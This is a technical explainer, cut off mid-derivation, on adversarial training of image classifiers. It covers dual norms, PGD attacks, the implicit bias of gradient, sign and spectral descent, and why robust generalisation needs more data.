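# Adversarial training and the implicit bias of optimisers: can the choice of optimiser reduce the data that robust training needs?

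## What are adversarial training, margins and implicit bias?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small changes to its input that are meant to cause errors. It tends to need far more data than ordinary training. Part of the reason may be the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. The question is whether a different optimiser could make the classifier equally robust with fewer examples.

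Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, argued that gradient descent, the standard optimiser, can lead adversarial training to solutions poorly suited to the attack. This connects research on attacks with research on what optimisers do when many solutions fit the data equally well. Both rest on the same geometry, which is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the input $x$ by a weight and adds up the results to get $\langle w,x\rangle$, where $w$ is the list of weights. The sign of this sum is the classifier's answer. If the correct label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the score $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive exactly when the answer is right.

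### Attacks and dual norms

Neural networks can fail under changes that no human would notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by moving every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. To study such attacks one has to fix what the attacker may do. The usual rule is a bound on the size of the change: an ℓp attack of radius $\varepsilon$ may replace $x$ by any $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where

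$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i| .$$

For $x=(2,1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an ℓ∞ attacker can change both coordinates by 0.1 and reach $(1.9, 1.1)$. An ℓ2 attacker can move a Euclidean distance of 0.1 and reach, for example, $(1.94, 1.08)$. An ℓ1 attacker must divide a total change of 0.1 between the coordinates and can reach, for example, $(2, 1.1)$. The same radius therefore allows a stronger attack in ℓ∞ than in ℓ1, and the difference grows with the number of coordinates.

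For a linear score, the dual norm of the weights determines how much damage each attacker can do. The dual of ℓp is ℓp*, where $1/p + 1/p^* = 1$, so ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are duals of each other and ℓ2 is its own dual. For the weights $w=(3,-4)$, the three norms are $\|w\|_1 = 7$, $\|w\|_2 = 5$ and $\|w\|_\infty = 4$.

The link between the two norms is Hölder's inequality, $|\langle w,\delta\rangle| \le \|w\|_{p^*}\|\delta\|_p$. If the attacker adds a change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, the score changes by $y\langle w,\delta\rangle$, and the inequality gives

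$$y\langle w,\delta\rangle \;\ge\; -\|w\|_{p^*}\|\delta\|_p \;\ge\; -\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*} .$$

So the attacker cannot lower the score by more than $\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$. The attacker can reach this bound with $\delta = -\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ for ℓ∞ and $\delta = -\varepsilon y\,w/\|w\|_2$ for ℓ2. For ℓ1, the attacker changes only the input with the largest $|w_i|$, by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score. For any $p$ strictly between 1 and ∞, the attacker makes $|\delta_i|$ proportional to $|w_i|^{p^*-1}$, with signs that oppose $yw_i$. The worst attack of radius $\varepsilon$ therefore lowers the score by exactly $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of $w$.

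This example uses the same points as the previous one. With $w=(3,-4)$, $x=(2,1)$ and label $+1$, the clean score is $6-4=2$. The ℓ∞ attacker moves $x$ to $(1.9,1.1)$, which lowers the score by $0.1\times 7$ to 1.3. The ℓ2 attacker lowers it to 1.5, and the ℓ1 attacker only to 1.6.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if a classifier has $n$ weights of average size $m$, the ℓ∞ attack shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$, so an attack that looks harmless with two inputs can have a large effect with many, even though no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images, and 99% under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

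### The min-max loss

Ordinary training chooses the parameters $\theta$ of a model $f$ to make a loss small on the training examples. Adversarial training first lets the attacker loose on every example:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f(x_i';\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this formulation standard. It is attractive because a low worst-case loss on an example guarantees that no allowed change to that example fools the model. This guarantee covers the training examples, and extends to new ones only as far as the model generalises. Theorists often call the method robust empirical risk minimisation.

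For a linear model, the inner problem has a closed-form solution in terms of the dual norm. With the exponential loss $e^{-u}$, where $u$ is the score, the worst-case loss on one example is $\exp(-y\langle w,x\rangle + \varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*})$. In the running example, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 raises the loss from $e^{-2}\approx 0.14$ to $e^{-1.3}\approx 0.27$.

This resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the size of $w$, except that the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$ is inside the loss. A usual penalty is added to the loss and keeps pulling the weights down throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the effect of the term inside the loss can fade once the model classifies the attacked examples with confidence. After that, the loss alone leaves much about the solution undetermined, so the choice of optimiser can affect the result.

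In a neural network the inner maximum has no such formula, and one has to search for it. The cheapest search is a single step, $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$, which Goodfellow and colleagues called the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and returns to the allowed region whenever it has left it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\big),$$

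where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves a point to the nearest one within the radius. (The name is a little confusing, since the attacker climbs the loss. The descent is on its negative.) Start again from $(2,1)$ with radius 0.1 and steps of 0.06. The loss rises as the score falls, so the sign vector is $(-1,+1)$. The first step leads to $(1.94, 1.06)$. The second would lead to $(1.88, 1.12)$, which is too far, and the projection brings it back to $(1.9, 1.1)$, the worst point found above.

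PGD finds the true maximum of the loss on a linear model, but on a network it may stop at a local maximum, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely find a much higher loss, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

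For the trainer's half of the problem, one runs PGD on each batch, replaces the inputs with the attacked versions, and takes an ordinary optimiser step on those. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

Training on the worst-case changes to an input reduces errors under attack far more than training on random changes. Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits. Training on attacked digits cut this error rate to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%, because the effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out in the network's score.

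### Margins, and the two ways of naming them

One can also turn the attacker's question round and ask how large an attack a classifier withstands. The score at $x$ reaches zero when $y\langle w,x\rangle - c\|w\|_{p^*} = 0$, so the ℓp distance from a correctly classified point to the decision boundary is

$$c = \frac{y\langle w,x\rangle}{\|w\|_{p^*}} .$$

For the running example, this gives an ℓ∞ distance of $2/7\approx 0.29$, an ℓ2 distance of $2/5 = 0.4$ and an ℓ1 distance of $2/4=0.5$. The ℓp-margin of a classifier on a training set is the smallest such distance over the training points, and the ℓp-margin of the data set itself is the largest that any $w$ achieves. The data are separable if some $w$ classifies every training point correctly. If the data set's ℓp-margin exceeds $\varepsilon$, the data stay separable under every ℓp attack of radius $\varepsilon$ and are called robustly separable.

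A related quantity, the robust margin, matters once the training loss includes the attack. It is the smallest score after the attack, divided by a chosen norm of $w$, which need not be the dual of the attack's norm. In the example, the worst ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 leaves a score of 1.3, and dividing by $\|w\|_2=5$ gives a robust margin of 0.26.

Most papers name a margin after the norm used to normalise the weights, but others name it after the norm that measures distance to the decision boundary, so it is easy to read some results backwards. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) follows the first convention and defines the "maximum ℓ∞-margin" as the largest value of $\min_i y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle$ over weights with $\|w\|_\infty\le 1$. Fixing the ℓ∞ norm of the weights means that this margin measures distance in ℓ1, so *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues,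 2024) describes the same result as a bias towards the maximum ℓ1-margin. A classifier with a large "ℓ∞-margin" under the first convention is well placed against ℓ1 attacks, but may be quite poor against ℓ∞ attacks. The two conventions agree only for ℓ2, which is its own dual. From here on, we name margins after the norm that measures distance.

### Steepest descent

An optimiser lowers the loss $L(w)$ step by step, guided by the gradient $\nabla L$. Which step of a given length lowers the loss fastest depends on how one measures length. Steepest descent in a norm $\|\cdot\|$ moves in the direction

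$$\Delta w = \arg\min_{\|u\|\le 1}\; \langle u, \nabla L(w)\rangle ,$$

and in its unnormalised form multiplies this direction by the dual norm of the gradient. Suppose the gradient is $(3,-1)$.

| Method | Norm of the step | Direction | Fall in loss per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | (−0.95, 0.32) | 3.16 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | (−1, 0) | 3 |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | (−1, 1) | 4 |

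Gradient descent moves directly opposite to the gradient. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest slope, which is why it tends to produce classifiers with few nonzero weights. Sign descent changes both weights by the same amount, even when their slopes differ. The last column gives the dual norm of the gradient, which does not rank the methods because a unit step in ℓ∞ is longer than a unit step in ℓ1. Without normalisation, the three steps are $(-3,1)$, $(-3,0)$ and $(-4,4)$, times the learning rate.

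The optimiser solves the same kind of problem as the attacker. It looks for the bounded change to the weights that lowers the loss most, while the attacker looks for the bounded change to the input that lowers the score most. Hölder's inequality gives the solution to both problems. The norm that bounds the change to the weights can be chosen separately from the norm that bounds the change to the input. A typical run of adversarial training uses sign steps on the pixels, because the attack is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, and a different kind of step on the weights.

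When the weights form a matrix, as in a layer of a neural network, further norms become available. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, steepest descent in the spectral norm, or spectral descent, moves in the direction $-UV^\top$: it keeps the singular directions of the gradient and sets all the nonzero singular values to one. For

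$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are 3 and 1, the spectral step is minus the identity matrix. Sign descent would subtract 1 from all four entries, and gradient descent would subtract a multiple of $G$ itself.

These methods are closely related to widely used optimisers. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) showed in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* that Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, reduces to sign descent without its running averages of past gradients. Shampoo, a less common optimiser, reduces to spectral descent in the same way. Muon, a newer optimiser for large language models, applies spectral descent to a running average of past gradients.

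### What ordinary training converges to

Suppose the training data are separable and there is no adversary. Infinitely many weight vectors then classify the data perfectly, and the loss does not single one out. The exponential loss and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-u})$ have no minimum here, because doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training. Only their direction determines the decision boundary, and the optimiser influences that direction. An optimiser's tendency to reach particular solutions that the loss does not single out is called its implicit bias.

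For gradient descent, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found the direction. From any starting point, and with any fixed step size below a limit set by the data, the weights behave like $\hat w \log t$ after $t$ steps, where $\hat w$ is the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for all } i .$$

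This is the hard-margin support vector machine, the classifier with the largest ℓ2-margin. (Minimising the norm while keeping every score at least 1 is equivalent, up to scaling, to maximising the smallest score per unit of norm.) The margin converges slowly, with its shortfall shrinking like $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar et al., 2018) extended this to steepest descent in any norm, with the optimiser's norm replacing $\|w\|_2$ in the problem above. Coordinate descent reaches the separator with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which has the largest ℓ∞-margin, and sign descent reaches the one with the smallest ℓ∞ norm, which has the largest ℓ1-margin. The result for coordinate descent was already known, because AdaBoost, a classical method for combining many weak classifiers into a strong one, is coordinate descent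 on the exponential loss.

A training set with a single point, $x=(2,1)$ with label $+1$, is enough to show the difference. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent always moves along $(2,1)$, coordinate descent changes only the first weight, and sign descent changes both weights equally. The distances from the point to the three decision boundaries are as follows.

| Optimiser | Direction of w | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
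|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.5 | **2.24** | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | **3** | 2.12 | 1.5 |

Each optimiser's classifier has the largest margin of the three in the distance dual to that optimiser's norm, and in no other. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 1.8 would change the predictions of the second and third classifiers but not the first, though all three fit the data perfectly. The choice of optimiser can therefore change the margin without changing the training error, but we can't infer anything about accuracy on new data from one training point.

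With more points, the result depends on the tail of the loss. The negative gradient of the exponential loss is

$$-\nabla L(w) = \sum_i e^{-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle}\, y_i x_i ,$$

a sum in which each example has a weight that falls exponentially with its score. Suppose two examples have scores 1 and 1.5, and training then scales the classifier up by a factor $g$. The farther example now counts $e^{-0.5g}$ times as much as the nearer one: 0.37 when $g=2$, and less than one part in 20,000 when $g=20$. In the end only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, contribute to the gradient. Gradient descent adds up such gradients, and as the weights grow the starting point ceases to matter, so the final direction is a positive combination of support vectors. That is precisely the optimality condition of the support vector machine. If the slope of the loss fell only like $1/u^2$,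 the farther example would go on counting 0.44 times as much as the nearer one however large the weights became, and this argument would break down.

For a general norm the proof is short if one lets the steps become infinitely small. Let $\gamma$ be the largest value of $\min_i y_i\langle u,x_i\rangle$ over all $u$ with $\|u\|\le 1$, and let $u$ attain it. Then

$$\|\nabla L\|_* \;\ge\; \langle u,-\nabla L\rangle = \sum_i e^{-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle}\,y_i\langle u,x_i\rangle \;\ge\; \gamma L ,$$

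where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The last step uses the fact that the exponential loss has a slope equal in size to its value. Steepest descent lowers the loss by $\|\nabla L\|_*$ per unit of distance travelled, so $\log(1/L)$ rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit. After training has taken the weights from $w_0$ to $w$, therefore, $\log(1/L(w)) \ge \gamma\|w-w_0\| + \log(1/L(w_0))$. And since the loss is at least as large as its largest term, the smallest score is at least $\log(1/L(w))$. Divide by $\|w\|$ and let $\|w\|$ grow: the smallest score per unit of norm approaches $\gamma$, and by definition it cannot go higher.

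Gunasekar and colleagues also showed that losses with a finite minimum behave differently. With the squared loss, gradient descent converges to the solution closest to its starting point. They found no comparable rule for steepest descent in other norms. In a small example with the ℓ4/3 norm, the end point changed with the step size, and even with tiny steps it was not the solution of smallest norm. With these losses, the early steps still affect the end point because the weights do not grow without bound.

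The classification result requires that steps not be too long for the current loss. Coordinate descent that jumps to the exact minimum along each coordinate can miss the maximum margin. Where several separators share the largest margin, as can happen for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the theorem determines the margin but not the direction. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved the corresponding result for any number of classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, and their proof also covers spectral descent.

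Real training most often violates the condition that every step use the whole training set, because it computes each step from a small batch. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, constructed data on which normalised steepest descent with small batches fails even to classify the training set correctly. With momentum, a running average of the gradients, the method reaches an approximately maximal margin, and the approximation improves with larger batches or longer averaging. With variance reduction, a correction that uses a full gradient computed once per pass through the data, it reaches the exact maximal margin at any batch size but converges more slowly. They also found data on which the method, using single-example batches and neither remedy, converges to a different kind of solution.

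## Why does robust training need so much data?

The results above describe where the weights end up on a fixed training set. How well a classifier withstands attacks on new inputs is a separate matter, and there are two ways to measure it. The robust generalisation gap is the accuracy under attack on the training set minus the accuracy under attack on new data. Sample efficiency is about the number of examples. Let $A_\varepsilon(m)$ be the accuracy on new data, under attacks of radius $\varepsilon$, that a method reaches after training on $m$ examples. To reach a target accuracy $a$, the method needs

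$$N(a) = \min\{m : A_\varepsilon(m)\ge a\}$$

examples, and the method with the smaller $N(a)$ is the more sample-efficient one at that target. The gap can mislead if one looks at it alone: a classifier that gives every input the same answer has practically no gap.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that fitted the training set even under attack. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, so its accuracy under attack was about 50 points lower on test images than on training images. On MNIST this gap was small, and accuracy under attack was around 90%. The team then trained on random subsets of different sizes and kept the best result at each size. On both data sets, and on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, networks needed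 many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy on clean images.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

To find out whether this was a fault of the networks, Schmidt and colleagues turned to a problem simple enough to solve on paper. Each class is a cloud of points around a centre, $+\theta^*$ for one class and $-\theta^*$ for the other:

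$$x = y\theta^* + \sigma g, \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d, \qquad \sigma = c\,d^{1/4},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates, $g$ is standard normal noise and $c$ is a small constant. A typical coordinate of the centre has size 1 and the noise is much larger, so a single coordinate says little about the label. All $d$ of them together say a lot.

The learner averages its $n$ examples, each multiplied by its label, and uses the result $\hat w$ as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights equal $\theta^*$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate. The typical size of a weight is therefore $s=\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$. On a new point, the score $y\langle \hat w,x\rangle$ has a mean of about $d$ and a standard deviation of about $\sigma s\sqrt d$. With one example, $s$ is close to $\sigma$, so the standard deviation is about $\sigma^2\sqrt d = c^2 d$. For $c=1/2$, the mean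 is then four standard deviations above zero, whatever the dimension, and the classifier is almost never wrong.

An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_1$, which is about $0.8\,\varepsilon s d$ if the coordinates of the centre are themselves normally distributed (0.8 is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable). After one example this is roughly $0.8\,\varepsilon c\, d^{5/4}$, which grows faster than the mean score of $d$. Without an attacker, the errors in the weights did little harm because their effects on the score had random signs and mostly cancelled, but the attacker chooses the signs so that the effects add up. The only remedy within this method is to shrink $s$ to a constant of order $1/\varepsilon$, which requires $n$ of order $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

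With $c=1/2$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, these approximations give the following numbers of examples for an error of at most 1%.

| Dimension | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 million | 1 | 15 |
| 100 million | 1 | 117 |

The theorems of Schmidt and colleagues make this precise. One example is enough for 1% ordinary error. Averaging also reaches 1% error under attack once $n\ge C\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, for radii between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$; below that range one example still suffices. In the other direction, if

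$$n \le C'\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

then every learner has an expected error under attack of at least $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1d)$, which is hardly better than giving the same answer to everything. ($C$ and $C'$ are constants.)

In the proof of the lower bound, the attacker shifts every example in a class by the same vector. Suppose the centre has a standard normal distribution, and let $\bar z$ be the learner's best estimate of it after $n$ examples. Given those examples, new positive examples scatter around $\bar z$ and new negative ones around $-\bar z$, with the same spread. If no coordinate of $\bar z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can separate them. A typical coordinate of $\bar z$ has size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$,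 and the largest of the $d$ coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that, so the attack works until $n$ reaches roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\log d)$.

This argument covers any rule that turns $n$ examples into a classifier, linear or not, even if the rule has unlimited computing power. No optimiser can beat the bound in this model, and plain averaging already comes within a factor of $\log d$ of it. But the bound is an average over all possible centres. Schmidt and colleagues noted that an algorithm could do better on real data if it had prior information, explicit or implicit, about the right answer. An optimiser's implicit bias is information of this kind. It helps if it fits the data and the attack, but an unsuitable bias can raise the number of examples needed well above the bound.

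Their second model shows how much a classifier suited to the data can reduce the number of examples needed. Here every coordinate of $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class centre with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$, where $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. To be robust, a linear learner needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$ examples, which at the relevant radii is again about $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound applies only to linear learners. If the classifier first replaces every coordinate by its sign, which makes it slightly non-linear, an attack of radius below 1 has no effect and one example is enough. On MNIST, where images are nearly black and white, a fixed thresholding layer substantially reduced the number of training images needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

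### Robust overfitting

A shortage of data also shows up during training. In ordinary deep learning, training for longer usually does not harm test accuracy. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the error on attacked test images reached its lowest point shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then rose while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting, and under ℓ∞ attacks it occurred on all four data sets they tried.

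| Data set | Radius | Lowest test error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Under ℓ2 attacks the damage was smaller on the first three, for example 28.4% against 31.1% on CIFAR-10.

The simplest remedy was to stop training early. This alone made plain adversarial training perform as well as TRADES, a newer method. The published TRADES error of 43.4% also came from a network saved early in training, and it rose to 50.6% when training ran to the end. The stopping point can be chosen without the test set. With 1,000 training images held back to choose it, a smaller network had an error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best stopping point in hindsight.

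When Rice and colleagues trained that smaller network to the end, other remedies did worse than early stopping. A penalty on the ℓ2 norm of the weights gave an error of 55.2%, a penalty on the ℓ1 norm gave 53.0%, and two common ways of altering the training images gave about 49%. Wider networks did better both at their best point and at the end of training, so the size of the network was not the cause of the problem. Only adding more data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 extra images, the best error fell to 40.2%.

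These experiments date from 2020, and robust overfitting is less of a problem with today's much larger training sets. They are still relevant to the choice of optimiser because many solutions fit the attacked training images, and the optimiser passed through better ones before reaching worse ones. Penalising the weights did not fix this with either of the two norms tested.

### Unlabelled and generated images

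An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, rather than people, had labelled the 500,000 images. The Gaussian model explains why this works. In that model, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier that is almost always right on clean points. That classifier can then label many more points, and their average gives a new classifier accurate enough to withstand attacks. This reduces the number of human labels needed, but not the total number of examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gave a more general reason. It split the error under attack into a part that measures accuracy on clean inputs and a part that measures whether the answer stays the same under attack. The second part can be measured without labels.

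*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) had assembled those images. Later papers used generated images instead of found photographs. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) added 100 million. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used up to 50 million from a better diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used up to 300 million. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) returned to 50 million but trained a different type of network.

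The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. All but the last come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of strong attacks called AutoAttack. The last comes from Wu and colleagues, who ran AutoAttack themselves. CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images.

| Work | Added images | Network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
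| Mądry and colleagues | none | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.0% |
| Rice and colleagues | none | WideResNet-34-20 | 53.4% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 unlabelled | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 million generated | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% |
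| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 million generated | ViT-L/2 | 75.0% |

In April 2026 the entry by Bartoldson and colleagues still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which did not include Wu and colleagues' network. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes and far fewer images of each, and the top entry for it on RobustBench reached only 42.7%, with 50 million generated images.

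The three rows that use WideResNet-28-10 are the easiest to compare. Training with 20 million images from the newer generator gave higher robust accuracy than training with 100 million from the older one, so quality seems to matter as well as quantity, though the training recipes also differed. Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a smaller vision transformer, varying only the share of generated images in its training data. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with the CIFAR-10 images alone, 73.8% when nine tenths of the images were generated, and 73.6% when all of them were.

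Scaling up current methods will probably not close the gap. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) noted in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that six years of progress had raised accuracy under attack from 44% to 71%, and that the best results often came from very large models and industrial computing budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. They estimated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with the methods of 2024, even with unlimited computing power. They also found that earlier record-setting methods had used more computation than their level of robustness required.

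More data is not certain to help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the difference in generalisation between a robust model and an ordinary one.

Generated images also complicate the meaning of sample efficiency. A generator trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs adds no new observations, and RobustBench does not class its output as extra data. The best methods have become far more sample-efficient since 2018 if only photographs are counted, but their networks train on thousands of times more images. Researchers can therefore credit an optimiser with saving data only if they hold both the number of photographs and the number of training images fixed.

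### How the optimiser came into it

The WideResNets in the table typically train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches. Wu and colleagues switched to Lion, an optimiser that steps along the signs of a running average of gradients, because vision transformers train badly with SGD. To check that the optimiser did not explain their result, they also trained a WideResNet-28-10 with Lion and got 67.4% robust accuracy, against 67.3% with SGD. A smaller vision transformer reached 71.3% robust accuracy with Lion, but with SGD its accuracy was only 75% even on clean images. This second comparison mostly shows that SGD failed to train the network properly, so it is not evidence of which optimiser finds the more robust solution when both fit the data.

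Ordinary networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet they generalise well. A common explanation is that gradient descent is biased towards small weights. Tsilivis and colleagues asked why the same bias is not enough to make adversarially trained networks generalise well too. They answered that gradient descent keeps the ℓ2 norm small, while bounds on the error under attack can favour a different norm. They also thought it plausible that robust overfitting comes from an implicit bias that takes hold late in training, since sign descent avoided it in one of their MNIST experiments where gradient descent did not.

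They concluded that searching for alternatives to gradient descent among first-order methods, which rely only on gradients, was a promising direction for adversarial training. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis and colleagues extended the theory of implicit bias to deep networks and posed as an open question whether such results can help to design adversarial training that needs fewer examples.

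## Which norm should be kept small for a given attack?

For an ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier, theory usually favours weights with a small ℓ1 norm. The benefit depends on the data and the radius of the attack, and for some data a small ℓ1 norm is the worse choice. Upper bounds that hold for any data distribution and an exact calculation for Gaussian data support these statements.

### Rademacher complexity

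A good fit to the training data means little if the learner could have fitted anything. Rademacher complexity measures how flexible a set of classifiers is by giving it random labels. Keep the $m$ training inputs, replace each label with a coin toss $\sigma_i=\pm1$, and find the classifier $f$ in the set $\mathcal F$ whose scores match the tosses best. The average match over all possible tosses is the complexity:

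$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

Coin tosses contain nothing to learn, so a set that matches them well could also match accidents in the real labels.

For linear classifiers the match is $\langle w,u\rangle$ with $u=\frac1m\sum_i\sigma_i x_i$. If the learner may use any weights with $\|w\|_2\le W$, the best choice points along $u$ and achieves $W\|u\|_2$. The random signs make the inputs partly cancel, so for inputs of length $B$ the complexity is at most $BW/\sqrt m$. If the limit is $\|w\|_1\le W$ instead, the best choice puts all the weight on the largest coordinate of $u$, and the complexity is at most

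$$\frac{W}{\sqrt m}\,\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{2\log(2d)} .$$

The logarithm appears because the learner can pick whichever of the $d$ coordinates happens to match the tosses best. Both expressions shrink like $1/\sqrt m$, so halving them takes four times as many examples.

A standard theorem turns complexity into a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every classifier in the set satisfies

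$$\text{error under attack} \;\le\; \hat L + 2\,\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

Here $\hat L$ is a training loss that assigns an attacked example 1 if its score is 0 or less, 0 if its score is at least 1, and a value in between otherwise. The set $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ contains the worst-case scores instead of the ordinary ones. The question is therefore how much larger $\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F})$ is than $\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)$, and how this depends on the norm that limits the weights.

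### What an attack adds

The worst ℓp attack lowers every score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$. Inserting this into the definition of the complexity gives

$$\frac1m\sum_i\sigma_i\big(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\big) = \langle w,u'\rangle-\varepsilon v\|w\|_{p^*},$$

with $u'=\frac1m\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i$ and $v=\frac1m\sum_i\sigma_i$. The term $\langle w,u'\rangle$ leads to the same complexity as before, because multiplying a coin toss by a fixed label gives another coin toss. The attack contributes the rest. The average $v$ of the tosses has a typical size of $1/\sqrt m$. When it is negative, large weights improve the match, and when it is positive, the best the learner can do with this term is to set the weights to zero. Large weights therefore help only half the time, which explains the factor of 2 in the denominator of the result. For weights with $\|w\|_r\le W$,

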